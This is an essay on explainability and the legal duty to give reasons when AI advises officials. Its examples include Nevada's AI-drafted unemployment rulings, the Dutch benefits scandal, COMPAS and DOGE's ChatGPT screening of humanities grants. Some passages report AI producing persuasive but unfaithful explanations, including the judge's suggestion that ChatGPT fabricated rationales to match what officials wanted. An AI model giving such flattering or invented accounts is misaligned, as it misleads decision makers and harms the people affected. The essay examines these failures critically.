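Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that nobody expects this much of people. A lender may decide within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, and sincerely give another reason afterwards. Even after months of thought, people tend to explain a major decision in a few sentences about one decisive factor. Zerilli and colleagues want software to be explained at the same level, in terms of something like beliefs and goals rather than internal machinery. Research summarised by the British Psychological Society supports part of this objection. The researchers argue that people overestimate how well they understand human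 decision makers, and that holding algorithms to a stricter standard could harm society if the algorithms are more accurate.

One reply is that people can inspect and redesign software. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, use the example of the Lion Air crash that killed 189 people. The control software of the Boeing 737 Max pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor had sent it the wrong angle. To prevent another crash, an engineer needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was going up would not help with this.

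Likewise, the grants office can quickly rerun the adviser on an application with the district removed, but it cannot make an officer forget an applicant's address and decide again. Günther and Kasirzadeh note that Zerilli and colleagues themselves want decisions to be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. By that standard, a quick test that is possible only for software is a good reason to require more transparency from software than from people.

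In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that people and AI systems are equally opaque, but thinks it matters what the opacity hides. Human minds are fairly alike and human prejudices are familiar, whereas AI systems vary widely, change fast and can discriminate in new ways. The hardship adviser is an example. A prejudiced officer would probably mark down everyone from the district, and colleagues might notice, but few people would think to look for a rule that counts the district only against applicants who have missed appointments.

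A third reply is that people feel pressure to act consistently with the reasons they have given, which can make those reasons true afterwards. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* discusses experiments in which people picked the more attractive of two faces. The researcher then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons. When they chose again later, they kept picking the face they had defended. A wrong explanation of a model, by contrast, stays wrong until someone corrects it. But the experiment also gives Zerilli and colleagues an example of people sincerely giving a false account of a choice they have just made.

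*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that an opaque decision can threaten the autonomy of the people it affects, whether a person or a machine makes it and even if the decision procedure works very well. If so, the same demand for transparency applies to both, and we don't have to compare them to justify it. That demand need not be for full access.

The double-standard objection is strongest against demands to see every detail of a model, and much weaker as a defense of false explanations. We accept short reasons from officials because we assume they are true. An official who decides based on the district but cites the missed appointments is in trouble when people find out.

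### When the full truth is unreadable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, quoted in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, points out that a completely faithful explanation of a model would be the model itself. Nobody could read such an explanation of a large neural network. According to *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which uses fake-review detection as its example, designers can therefore end up with explanations that are true to the model but useless to people, or with readable ones that have little to do with what the model did.

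Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations in Automated Decision-Making*, respond by relaxing the requirement that explanations be true. They count a reason as an explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, enables the listener to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. Newton's mechanics, for example, still explains a great deal, although physicists now have a better theory. The story that Thor causes thunder with his hammer might tell people what to do about thunder, but it is too far from the truth to be a good explanation. Besold and Uckelman leave open how close to the truth an explanation has to be.

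The law determines much of what the officer needs from an explanation. The officer needs to know whether anything other than a permitted ground changed the advice, but does not need every weight in the model. In the hardship case, one sentence is enough: "The adviser recommended refusal because the applicant missed appointments and lives in this district, and would not have done so without both." An explanation that omits the district fails even Besold and Uckelman's test, because it leaves the officer less able to act in an informed way. Designers can simplify an explanation a great deal without dropping a detail that would reverse the recommendation.

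This is harder when a model has hundreds of inputs. If an applicant's school, landlord and bus pass could together reveal the district, setting the district to "no" might not change the output, and the model would wrongly pass the removal test. Stand-ins like these also let Lakkaraju and Bastani build their misleading surrogates. The office would have to remove all the stand-ins together, or compare its decisions inside and outside the district.

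Rudin's solution is to use models that people can read in the first place. This may reduce accuracy less than one would expect, as Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The hardship adviser is already simple enough to read, because its four possible scores fit in a small table. An officer with that table could see that the recommendation depended on where the applicant lives, and would know to ignore it. The officer would then have to decide whether the missed appointments alone justify refusing the grant.

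## The case for requiring people to reason for themselves

An officer who ignores the adviser's recommendation still has to decide whether missed appointments are enough to refuse someone a grant. Some legal scholars think this judgment is the most important part of the job and that no explanation can replace it. In their view, an officer who must give reasons for a decision must also think it through.

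### The duty to consider

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, accepts that some decisions need little or no human reasoning. A video of a car passing a red light is enough to justify a ticket, and a website can issue fishing licences as long as people can appeal to a person fairly quickly. But he thinks such cases are rare. Most government decisions need reasons, and agencies used to need people to come up with them. Language models remove that need because they can imitate the wording of past rulings, so an agency could have a reason for every decision without anyone having done any reasoning.

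Pasquale relies on Tickner v Chapman, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. The women refused to say publicly why the land was sacred. The law on Aboriginal heritage required a minister to consider the representations sent to him, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett said that the minister had to apply his own mind to them. Others could help him find out what the representations contained, but he could not "simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others". Justice Kiefel was stricter about summaries, reasoning that a minister who read only a summary would be considering someone else's view of the representations. She added that he had to appreciate who was making them.

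Suppose the hardship applicant wrote a letter explaining that one missed appointment fell during a hospital stay. Under Burchett's approach, the officer could learn about the stay from an AI summary that mentioned it, but would have to decide personally how much it mattered. Under Kiefel's approach, the officer would have to know what the letter itself said.

Pasquale notes that British and Australian courts may also hear challenges to officials who rely too heavily on technology and fail to use their own discretion. American law has no equivalent doctrine, but its courts ask whether an agency has articulated a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to its choice. Pasquale thinks the word "articulate" suggests that someone must have thought about the matter. The word is weak support for that requirement, since a model could draft an explanation that connects the facts to the choice.

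### Nevada's draft rulings

Pasquale's main example is Nevada, where a state employee called a referee hears appeals against decisions about unemployment benefits and then writes a ruling. Four years after the pandemic began to overwhelm the system, the state still had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The state said it turned to AI because it had too few referees for so many cases (Route Fifty, *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025).

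Nevada hired Google to build a tool that reads the hearing transcript and other documents and drafts a ruling. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the tool retrieves relevant material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, and a language model uses that material to write the draft. The referee must approve the draft before the agency issues it.

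The agency was preparing to launch the tool in March 2026. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, the process takes between 10 minutes and several hours. The tool therefore saves little or no time on the simplest appeals and the most on complicated ones, where a referee would otherwise have spent hours on the evidence.

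In the agency's tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. The director says the agency has fixed both problems. The contract requires nine out of ten drafts to be correct, as judged by state workers, and the state wants a slightly higher rate. If the tool only just met the contract, referees would have to catch about 1,000 wrong drafts in every 10,000 appeals.

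The procedure also makes it easier to agree than to disagree. Under the plan that Pasquale quotes, a referee who agrees with a draft signs it, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. Investigating discrepancies is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but it means that nobody investigates a referee who agrees with a bad draft. The recruiting director described a similar imbalance, feeling that only departures from the AI's advice needed defending.

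A claimant who loses because of a mistake may have trouble correcting it in court. Experts quoted by Pasquale warn that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. American courts often defer on disputed facts and on whether a witness is believable. That makes sense if the referee has listened to the witnesses and weighed their testimony. But if the referee has merely signed a draft and the court defers to it, the claimant may never get a person's judgement on the evidence. This is the best argument for Pasquale's position, and it holds whether or not machines can think.

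Unlike the Australian minister, Nevada referees who sign rulings on hearings they held themselves have heard the claimant directly, so the tool is not their only source for what the claimant said. But the tool weighs the evidence before they do, and Burchett said the minister could not hand over that task.

### Institutions and their inferences

In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, an essay based on a 2026 paper, Cofone argues that courts and agencies must defend the reasoning behind their decisions even when AI makes this harder. His example is the Dutch tax authority, which for most of the 2010s used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims received no information about why the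 scores were high. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) puts the number at about 35,000. It says parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros they had never owed, families lost their homes, and the state took more than 2,000 children into care. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, eventually resigned over the scandal.

People who judge explanations by their faithfulness can also cite this case, because a faithful explanation would have shown the reviewers that nationality was raising the scores. But Cofone's argument would still apply even if the algorithm had ignored nationality. A high score might have been a good reason to check a family's childcare receipts, but it could not show that the family had committed fraud. To accuse the family, the authority needed evidence from their file and an argument it could defend.

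Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also gives its staff no explanation of its risk scores, but it does not tell them which claims the model referred, so they cannot treat a referral as a sign of guilt. The Dutch reviewers knew that the system had flagged a family as suspicious but not why, so they could not check whether the suspicion was justified, but knowing about it was enough to prejudice them.

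Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents a paper that applies the same idea to judges. De Oliveira argues that a court has authority over the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification specific to their case. The proposed "Motivated Adjudication Continuity Standard" allows AI to support decisions but not to replace the judge's own reasoning as the basis of the ruling. De Oliveira argues that statistical systems cannot provide such a justification because they find correlations, whereas parties need reasons about their own case. This is a good objection to a risk score, but it is less convincing against a language model that has drafted a detailed answer to the hearing transcript. In both cases, the judge would still have to be able to defend the ruling.

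Some judicial authorities have set similar limits. In June 2026, the supreme court of Buenos Aires province banned the use of automated systems and commercial chatbots to assess evidence or form verdicts, according to the Russian newspaper Российская газета (*В Аргентине запретили использовать ИИ в судопроизводстве*, 2026). The court said the judicial function cannot be delegated. Spain's judicial council issued an instruction on AI the same year. *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial* (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026), a judges' association bulletin that discusses the instruction, accepts AI as an aid but warns that help with drafting can turn into delegation unnoticed. One of its articles proposes that judicial independence should include "cognitive independence", a judge's ability to form their own view.

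### Four functions of giving reasons

If the duty to give reasons is partly a duty to think, even an accurate explanation from a machine may not do what reasons are meant to do in law. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) tests this by identifying four functions of reason-giving in law and examining which of them a machine's explanation can serve.

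| Function | When a person gives reasons | When a machine decides and explains |
|---|---|---|
| Better decisions | The person takes more care | The machine feels no pressure to take care |
| Due process | The affected person can prepare a challenge | A layperson may be unable to understand or trust the explanation |
| Respect for agency | Both people are treated as able to act on reasons | No human decision maker is present, and a machine may be unable to show respect |
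| Authority | People accept the decision more readily | People may accept it even when it is wrong |

The first function explains why the analysis supports a duty of thought. People who know they will have to write reasons tend to work more slowly and look for a decision they can defend. They worry about their reputation, their colleagues' approval and what will happen if a court reviews their work. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023), a longer version of the analysis by the same researchers, describes reason-giving as a tool designed for human decision makers. Jurors usually don't have to give reasons, but they must deliberate together, which also restrains their judgement.

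Prediction models do not respond to such pressures, and they generally do not use the explanations that other tools produce for their output. Language models that reason in writing before they answer are a partial exception, because this reasoning can affect the answer. But unlike human decision makers, they do not risk their careers if a court finds the reasoning poor.

On due process, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that feature attributions provide clues about a model, and an expert has to investigate those clues and translate them for the affected person. That person may also have good reason to distrust the attributions, since a lender and a rejected borrower want different things from an explanation. This part of the argument goes too far, because one true sentence about Bob's model would have been enough for Alice to complain of sex discrimination.

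The third function of giving reasons is to show respect for both people involved. Giving reasons treats the affected person as someone who can assess and criticise a decision, even when no appeal is possible. It also treats the decision maker as someone who acts for a purpose. Replacing the decision maker with a machine removes that respect for the decision maker. The researchers leave open whether a machine can show respect for the affected person.

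Machine explanations do well only on the fourth function, authority. People are more willing to accept decisions that come with reasons, and language models are good at writing them. The researchers cite a study which found that GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, could produce reasonable and coherent explanations even for wrong or nonsensical answers. They also cite evidence that people are more likely to comply with a computer's request when it comes with a "placebic" justification, which looks like a reason but contains no useful information.

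This result is worrying because a human decision maker's reasons are supposed to get their authority from the other three functions. An applicant has some reason to accept a refusal if the officer has thought about it carefully, answered the applicant's arguments and given them what they need to appeal. A machine explanation can persuade the applicant to accept a refusal without any of this, and may even stop them from making an appeal that would have succeeded.

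Researchers and companies may also have reasons to develop explanations that persuade. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of hundreds of papers that found research on explanations for transparency had levelled off or declined, while research on using them to build trust and persuade users had grown sharply. A later experiment tested whether explanations could make passengers in a simulated self-driving car comfortable enough not to take over the controls. That might be useful if the car is driving safely, but passengers' greater comfort is not evidence of safe driving.

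The analysis mainly concerns machines that replace the decision maker. When an AI only advises, the hardship officer still has to answer to colleagues and courts, and writing the letter can still make the officer think. The first function survives if the officer works out the reasons, but it may mostly be lost if the officer signs a letter the AI drafted. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no alternative.

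### Clerks and heavy caseloads

Ministers and judges relied on other people's work long before AI. American law clerks draft judges' opinions, sometimes entirely. Spill's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* defends the practice by arguing that an opinion is a message from an institution, so it matters little who wrote the words. If so, a referee should be able to sign an AI's draft as readily as a judge signs a clerk's.

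Pasquale first replies that a clerk applies the law to a world the clerk has experienced, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text and cannot appreciate what a refusal would do to an applicant. He thinks legal decisions should involve emotional as well as intellectual engagement. But the referee cannot tell whether a draft's analysis is right just by knowing how a system produced it. Pasquale's second and better reply is that, under Tickner, even an excellent human assistant could not have done the minister's weighing for him. To be consistent, Pasquale must also object to a judge who signs a clerk's draft without thinking about it.

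De Oliveira does not have to object to all borrowed words. European human rights law sometimes lets judges meet their duty to give reasons by endorsing a lower court's reasoning. His demand that judges write the reasons themselves therefore seems stricter than necessary. Requiring them to be able to defend the reasons seems closer to what matters. A referee who can explain, without asking the tool, why the claimant's main argument failed has made the draft's reasons their own.

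Time is a more serious problem. Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection, another Australian case about the duty to consider, involved more than 700 pages of submissions. Pasquale would require a minister to give personal attention to the core arguments and any supporting points that might decide the case, but not to read every page. If there are too many cases for this, he says, the government needs more ministers, or parliament should let more people make the decisions.

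Lower courts are in a similar position. They have far more cases than the US Supreme Court and far fewer resources for each one, according to Balkinization's *When and How Should Courts Use AI* (2024). Boughey's *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that language models have drastically increased the work of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Hiring more people costs money, and an unemployed person may run out of money while waiting months for a careful ruling. But Nevada's pandemic backlog had subsided before the launch, so the state can no longer use it to justify hurried reviews.

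### The defence of rubber-stamping

The legal scholar Adam Samaha goes further and defends some rubber-stamping. In the abstract of his article *Rubber Stamps*, published on the regulation blog Notice & Comment, he argues that the practice can produce good enough decisions at a tolerable cost, or be the best available response to too much work. He thinks complaints about it often distract from more important questions about power and results.

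Samaha's case is strongest when the adviser is more accurate than the person who checks it. In an experiment that Buijsman cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews would have done much better if they had accepted every answer the system gave them. If benefit appeals worked like this, requiring decision makers to reason for themselves would make more people lose money they were entitled to.

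But a hotel review is either fake or genuine, whereas benefits law has ambiguous terms and calls for judgement, so two careful referees might disagree about whether someone had a good reason to leave a job. Nevada's 90% target also measures how often state workers agree with the tool, so the state can use that target only as long as those workers can judge an appeal for themselves. Nevada senator Skip Daly worries that they will lose the habit: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

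Rubber-stamping also raises some concern about who holds power. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates Samaha's subject with DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. DOGE had no authority to end government programmes, so it needed approval from bodies that did. An AI adviser has no authority either, but if a referee signs whatever it drafts, the adviser's developers can shape rulings that the law entrusted to the referee.

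### Proving that someone thought

Anyone who wants to impose a duty to think has to explain how a court could enforce it, because a careful referee and a careless one may sign the same draft, and the claimant will then receive the same letter. Samaha finds that American law largely permits rubber-stamping and that, where it does require thought, the requirement is modest and probably unenforceable.

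He discusses "thoughtfulness audits", in which someone checks whether decision makers really considered their cases, and live explanations, in which they must explain their decisions in person. He thinks measures like these are the most effective but the most expensive. He adds, in a passage that Pasquale quotes, that rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, and that courts often lack the practical means to set up audits of other institutions.

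Indirect evidence can help show whether a referee reviewed a ruling properly. If a referee approves a complicated ruling two minutes after receiving it, the review was inadequate. An agency can record review times and occasionally ask a referee to explain a ruling without the draft in front of them. Courts can also examine how officials used the software, as they did in an American ruling on humanities grants and several Canadian cases. But this evidence can't prove that a referee who spent half an hour on a file thought about it well.

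The trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues suggests that officers may not know how much they thought for themselves either. If the office withheld the risk score until an officer had reached a provisional decision, it would at least know what the officer thought before seeing the score.

This would still not solve every problem in the hardship case. If officers review only the applications that the adviser flags, and the office pays the rest automatically, even officers who think carefully about every file will never see an applicant from outside the district with the same record.

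## What North American courts ask of officials who used software or AI

Suppose the hardship applicant suspects that something besides the missed appointments led to the refusal, and asks a court to review the decision. The judge will see the letter and the office's file, but may not see what the adviser told the officer, and will be reluctant to ask what the officer was thinking. American and Canadian courts developed their rules for such cases long before offices used AI, and have mostly applied the same rules to decisions that involve AI.

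### Reasons given at the time

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during a reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors. It said that the courts had long forbidden managers to profit in this way. The Supreme Court found that earlier rulings had not forbidden this. The SEC's lawyers also argued that the agency's experience with reorganisations justified the result, but the Court refused to consider a reason that the SEC had not relied on when it made its decision, and sent the case back. The SEC then reached the same result, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

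*Chenery* is the source of the American rule against after-the-fact reasons. The rule binds federal agencies, but the hardship office can serve as an example. If the records showed that the applicant had attended every appointment, the office's lawyer could not defend the refusal by telling the judge that the applicant also earned too much. The office would have to decide again. Even if it refused again because of the income, the applicant would have had a chance to answer the new point, and the people whom the law put in charge of grants would have made the decision.

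The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must examine the relevant data, address the important aspects of the problem, and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. It must also not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. In that case, a federal agency had dropped a rule requiring carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency argued that most carmakers would choose belts that passengers could easily detach, so the rule might do little for safety. The Court pointed out that this objection applied to detachable belts, and that the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

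Both rulings concern whether the reasons given are adequate, and neither rules out the problem Pasquale warns about, which is reasons given without any reasoning behind them. Reasons that a language model drafts before the letters go out are not after-the-fact, even if nobody has thought about them.

### When judges look behind the reasons

American judges don't routinely check whether officials acted on their stated reasons. *United States v. Morgan* (1941) concerned the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents' lawyers questioned him in court about how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said he should never have had to answer. Nobody may question judges about how they reached a ruling, and the Court thought officials deserved the same respect.

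Five years earlier, in the same dispute, the Court had said that "the one who decides must hear". Together, the two rulings require officials to consider the evidence but usually prevent anyone from questioning them about whether they did. The main exception, from a 1971 case about a motorway through a Memphis park, applies when there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows the kind of evidence needed to overcome this protection. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Justice Department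 asked for it only after he had approached the Attorney General. A majority of the Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back.

The same ruling held that the law allowed Ross to add the question and that the evidence before him could support the choice. He lost because his reasons, though adequate or close to it, were not sincere. But the Court said that an official may also have unstated reasons for a decision, and that a court should not reject the stated reason merely because politics played a part.

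A hardship officer who refused the grant out of prejudice against the district but cited the missed appointments would be in the same position as Ross, if the evidence came out. An officer whom the adviser had misled would be in a different position, having believed the explanation and acted on it, and the letter would not be contrived.

### A secret score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided whether a judge could use a risk score that neither the judge nor the defendant could fully examine. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of taking part in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the trial judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated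 its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how the program weighed its inputs.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the program had produced it. The court replied that he could check the information that went into it, much of which came from public records and his own answers. This reply is weak because Loomis, like the hardship applicant, could find that the inputs were correct and still not know how they were combined.

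The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must cite other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must include a warning to judges about its limits, including the company's secrecy and concerns that the program may rate minority offenders as riskier than they are.

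Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court thought this made the scores more accurate, and said he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. So a defendant may lose even when a score includes a forbidden factor, if the judge saw only the score and never thought about the factor. On this reasoning, the hardship officer's refusal would be protected because the officer did not know about the district's effect.

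The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. An agency that defended itself similarly would risk breaking the rule in *Chenery*. People also may not be able to know whether a score changed their decision, given the finding that people who followed ChatGPT's moral advice underestimated its influence on them. Requiring independent grounds makes a sentence more likely to be defensible, but it can't establish that the score made no difference.

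### How DOGE chose the humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. In May 2026, Judge McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unlawful. Much of her 143-page opinion is about how two officials used ChatGPT.

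Congress gave the power to award these grants to NEH's chairperson, who must normally wait for a recommendation from a council made up mostly of private citizens with expertise in the humanities. Cancellations were rare. An official who had worked at NEH for about 20 years could recall only a couple, and his examples involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

Early in 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, and staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated recent grants as high, medium, low or "not applicable". The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) then sent the NEH Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties with no experience of government or of judging humanities projects. Fox searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted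 the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The two men read the short descriptions in a spreadsheet but none of the applications.

Fox also wanted to cancel grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required a reply of under 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No" and included an explanation. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted that he was unsure how it interpreted the term.

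Some of the explanations are baffling. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York, because the work would preserve and celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. It also answered yes for a medical humanities course at Georgetown University, because the course would improve the well-being of students preparing for careers in health. For a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, the explanation only described the project and added "#DEI".

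Other explanations point clearly to race. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature, because the programme "focuses on veterans". Comparing the two answers is only a rough removal test, because the projects also differed in other ways. Fox could have run a proper test by deleting "Chinese American" from the first description and asking ChatGPT again.

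Fox pasted the explanations under the heading "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheets that he and Cavanaugh used to choose which grants to cancel. He sent the results to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, without telling him that ChatGPT had written the explanations. McDonald noticed that some of them showed no connection with DEI and asked for those grants to continue, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request.

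DOGE staff drafted and sent the cancellation letters under McDonald's name, and he testified that he had not typed the signature. One version stated that the grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the recipients had materially failed to comply with the grant agreement. According to McMahon, DOGE had not examined whether they had complied. That version did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

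In this case, the explanation that came with the advice was almost unrelated to the reasons in the letter. A recipient who got only the letter might have spent months proving that they had kept to the terms of the grant, when the officials had cancelled it because the project was about Jewish women in the Holocaust.

### Getting hold of the record

The recipients learned about ChatGPT only because they sued. American courts review an agency's decision on the "whole record", which covers everything the decision makers considered, directly or indirectly. The government first produced 27 documents, all from NEH. They did not show who had chosen the grants or how, and did not mention keyword searches or AI. According to Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a summary of one of the two lawsuits the court heard together, the government insisted it did not have to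 go beyond this record, and the plaintiffs said it had refused to search DOGE's files at all.

In December 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and let the plaintiffs question officials and obtain more documents. She relied on the rule against after-the-fact reasons and on the census case, in which the Supreme Court had said that the law requires "genuine justifications for important decisions". She wrote that she could not tell whether the government's stated reasons were its real ones without the missing material. The plaintiffs then received about 3,700 documents, which included the first evidence about ChatGPT.

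In July 2025, the judge had found that the plaintiffs were unlikely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its powers, but the emails and spreadsheets changed her mind, and she ruled for them on that point. The plaintiffs also complained that the officials had lost messages on Signal, an app that can delete them automatically. She refused to penalise the government, partly because the surviving evidence was enough for the plaintiffs to win. Future plaintiffs may have less evidence, because Fox had kept ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet only because he needed them for his list. An official who asked the same questions one at a time in a chat window might leave no record for a court to examine.

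### What the judge decided

News coverage of the ruling emphasised different parts of it. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) summarised it as a finding that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics. That was one of three grounds on which McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs:

1. The cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The government had singled out 1,057 grants because it thought they expressed a view in favour of DEI. It had also targeted grants because of their association with the Biden administration.
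2. They violated the guarantee of equal protection in the Fifth Amendment, because officials had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants.
3. DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH's grants.

She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which courts apply the *State Farm* test. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear those claims, and winning them would have given the plaintiffs nothing more. So the ruling does not establish that an agency acts irrationally when it relies on a one-line answer from a chatbot, though she clearly had a low opinion of the method.

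The constitutional claims allowed her to go further into the officials' motives than a court would under *Morgan*. When people claim that the government punished them for their views, the court has to determine the real ground for the decision. A letter that honestly said, "We are cancelling this grant because your project is about Jewish women", would still have been unlawful. It also did not matter whether a project really had anything to do with DEI. Many did not, but the officials cancelled them because they thought they did.

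The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine, who said the devil made her do it, and to a lawyer blaming software for the AI-invented citations in a filing. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could identify a case in which he had disagreed with an answer and spared the grant. When lawyers asked him about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob murdered Black Americans in 1873, he agreed that it counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

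Baum and colleagues worried that when an AI system contributes to a wrongful decision, there may be nobody to hold responsible. There was no such gap in this case, because the government had made ChatGPT's classifications its own. But the officials had ChatGPT's explanations in front of them, and many openly mentioned race or sex, whereas Herbert, the personnel manager who trusts a biased hiring system, has no such warning. McMahon's principle that AI classifications become the government's own once it adopts them is broad enough to cover a government official in Herbert's position. It is less clear that someone who sued over that official's decision would win. McMahon treated the grants as a case of explicit classification by race and other traits, but someone who challenges a rule that is neutral on its face, such as one about districts, usually has to prove that officials intended to discriminate.

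McMahon did not test whether ChatGPT's explanations were faithful. She suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred what the officials wanted and produced rationales to match. Yet in her equal protection analysis, she said hundreds of rationales made clear that ChatGPT had classified a grant solely because it involved a particular race, sex or similar trait. If ChatGPT invented the rationales, they are not evidence of why it answered yes. This did not affect the result, because Fox adopted the rationales and defended several under oath. But when an official says he followed a recommendation without reading the explanation, a court will need better evidence of how the software reached it.

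McDonald's role in the case is relevant to the idea that the decision maker has to do the reasoning. He insisted that he had been the "final decider", but he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not. In McMahon's view, someone who cannot explain such differences "plainly is not one who exercises meaningful decisionmaking authority". The remark could apply to any official who signs whatever a system recommends, but it is narrower as a legal precedent because McDonald did object and DOGE overruled him. He lacked the power to decide, unlike a referee who approves AI drafts without reading them.

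The judgment cancelled the letters and barred the government from enforcing them, but did not order it to pay out the money. The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, according to Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was ongoing in late August.

### Canada's standard and the Chinook tool

Canadian courts look first at the written reasons. The leading case, *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), concerned a man born in Toronto to undercover Russian spies. An official cancelled his citizenship certificate because the law denies birthright citizenship to children of a foreign government's employees. The Supreme Court of Canada found the decision unreasonable because the official had not addressed strong arguments that this exclusion applied only when the parents had diplomatic immunity, which the spies did not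 have.

Under *Vavilov*, an official's reasons must be internally coherent and must justify the decision in light of the facts and the law. The official has to have justified the outcome, not just reached one that could be justified. Much as in *Chenery*, a court may not fill a serious gap with its own reasons. Officials don't have to answer every argument or write like judges, but they must give fuller reasons when more is at stake for the person affected. A court reads the reasons together with the file, so a short note can be enough if the file makes the official's thinking clear.

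Courts have applied this standard to decisions made with software mainly in immigration cases. Canada's immigration department built Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to help its officers process large numbers of visa applications. It copies information from the main case system into a spreadsheet, where an officer can see many applications at once, and it offers standard wording for refusals. The department says that Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions. If so, it still influences what an officer sees and writes, although it is not an AI adviser in the full sense.

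In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that AI, in the form of Chinook, had made the decision. The Federal Court said that an officer had made it, and upheld the refusal. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which does not fit the department's description of Chinook, but thought this made no difference. The court had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable under *Vavilov*, and asking for more would "elevate process over substance".

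Chinook came up again before the Federal Court in *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, also in 2023, and in *Mehrara* in 2024. The court again applied *Vavilov*. An applicant who challenges a decision because of Chinook therefore has to connect the tool to a fault in the reasons or show that the procedure was unfair.

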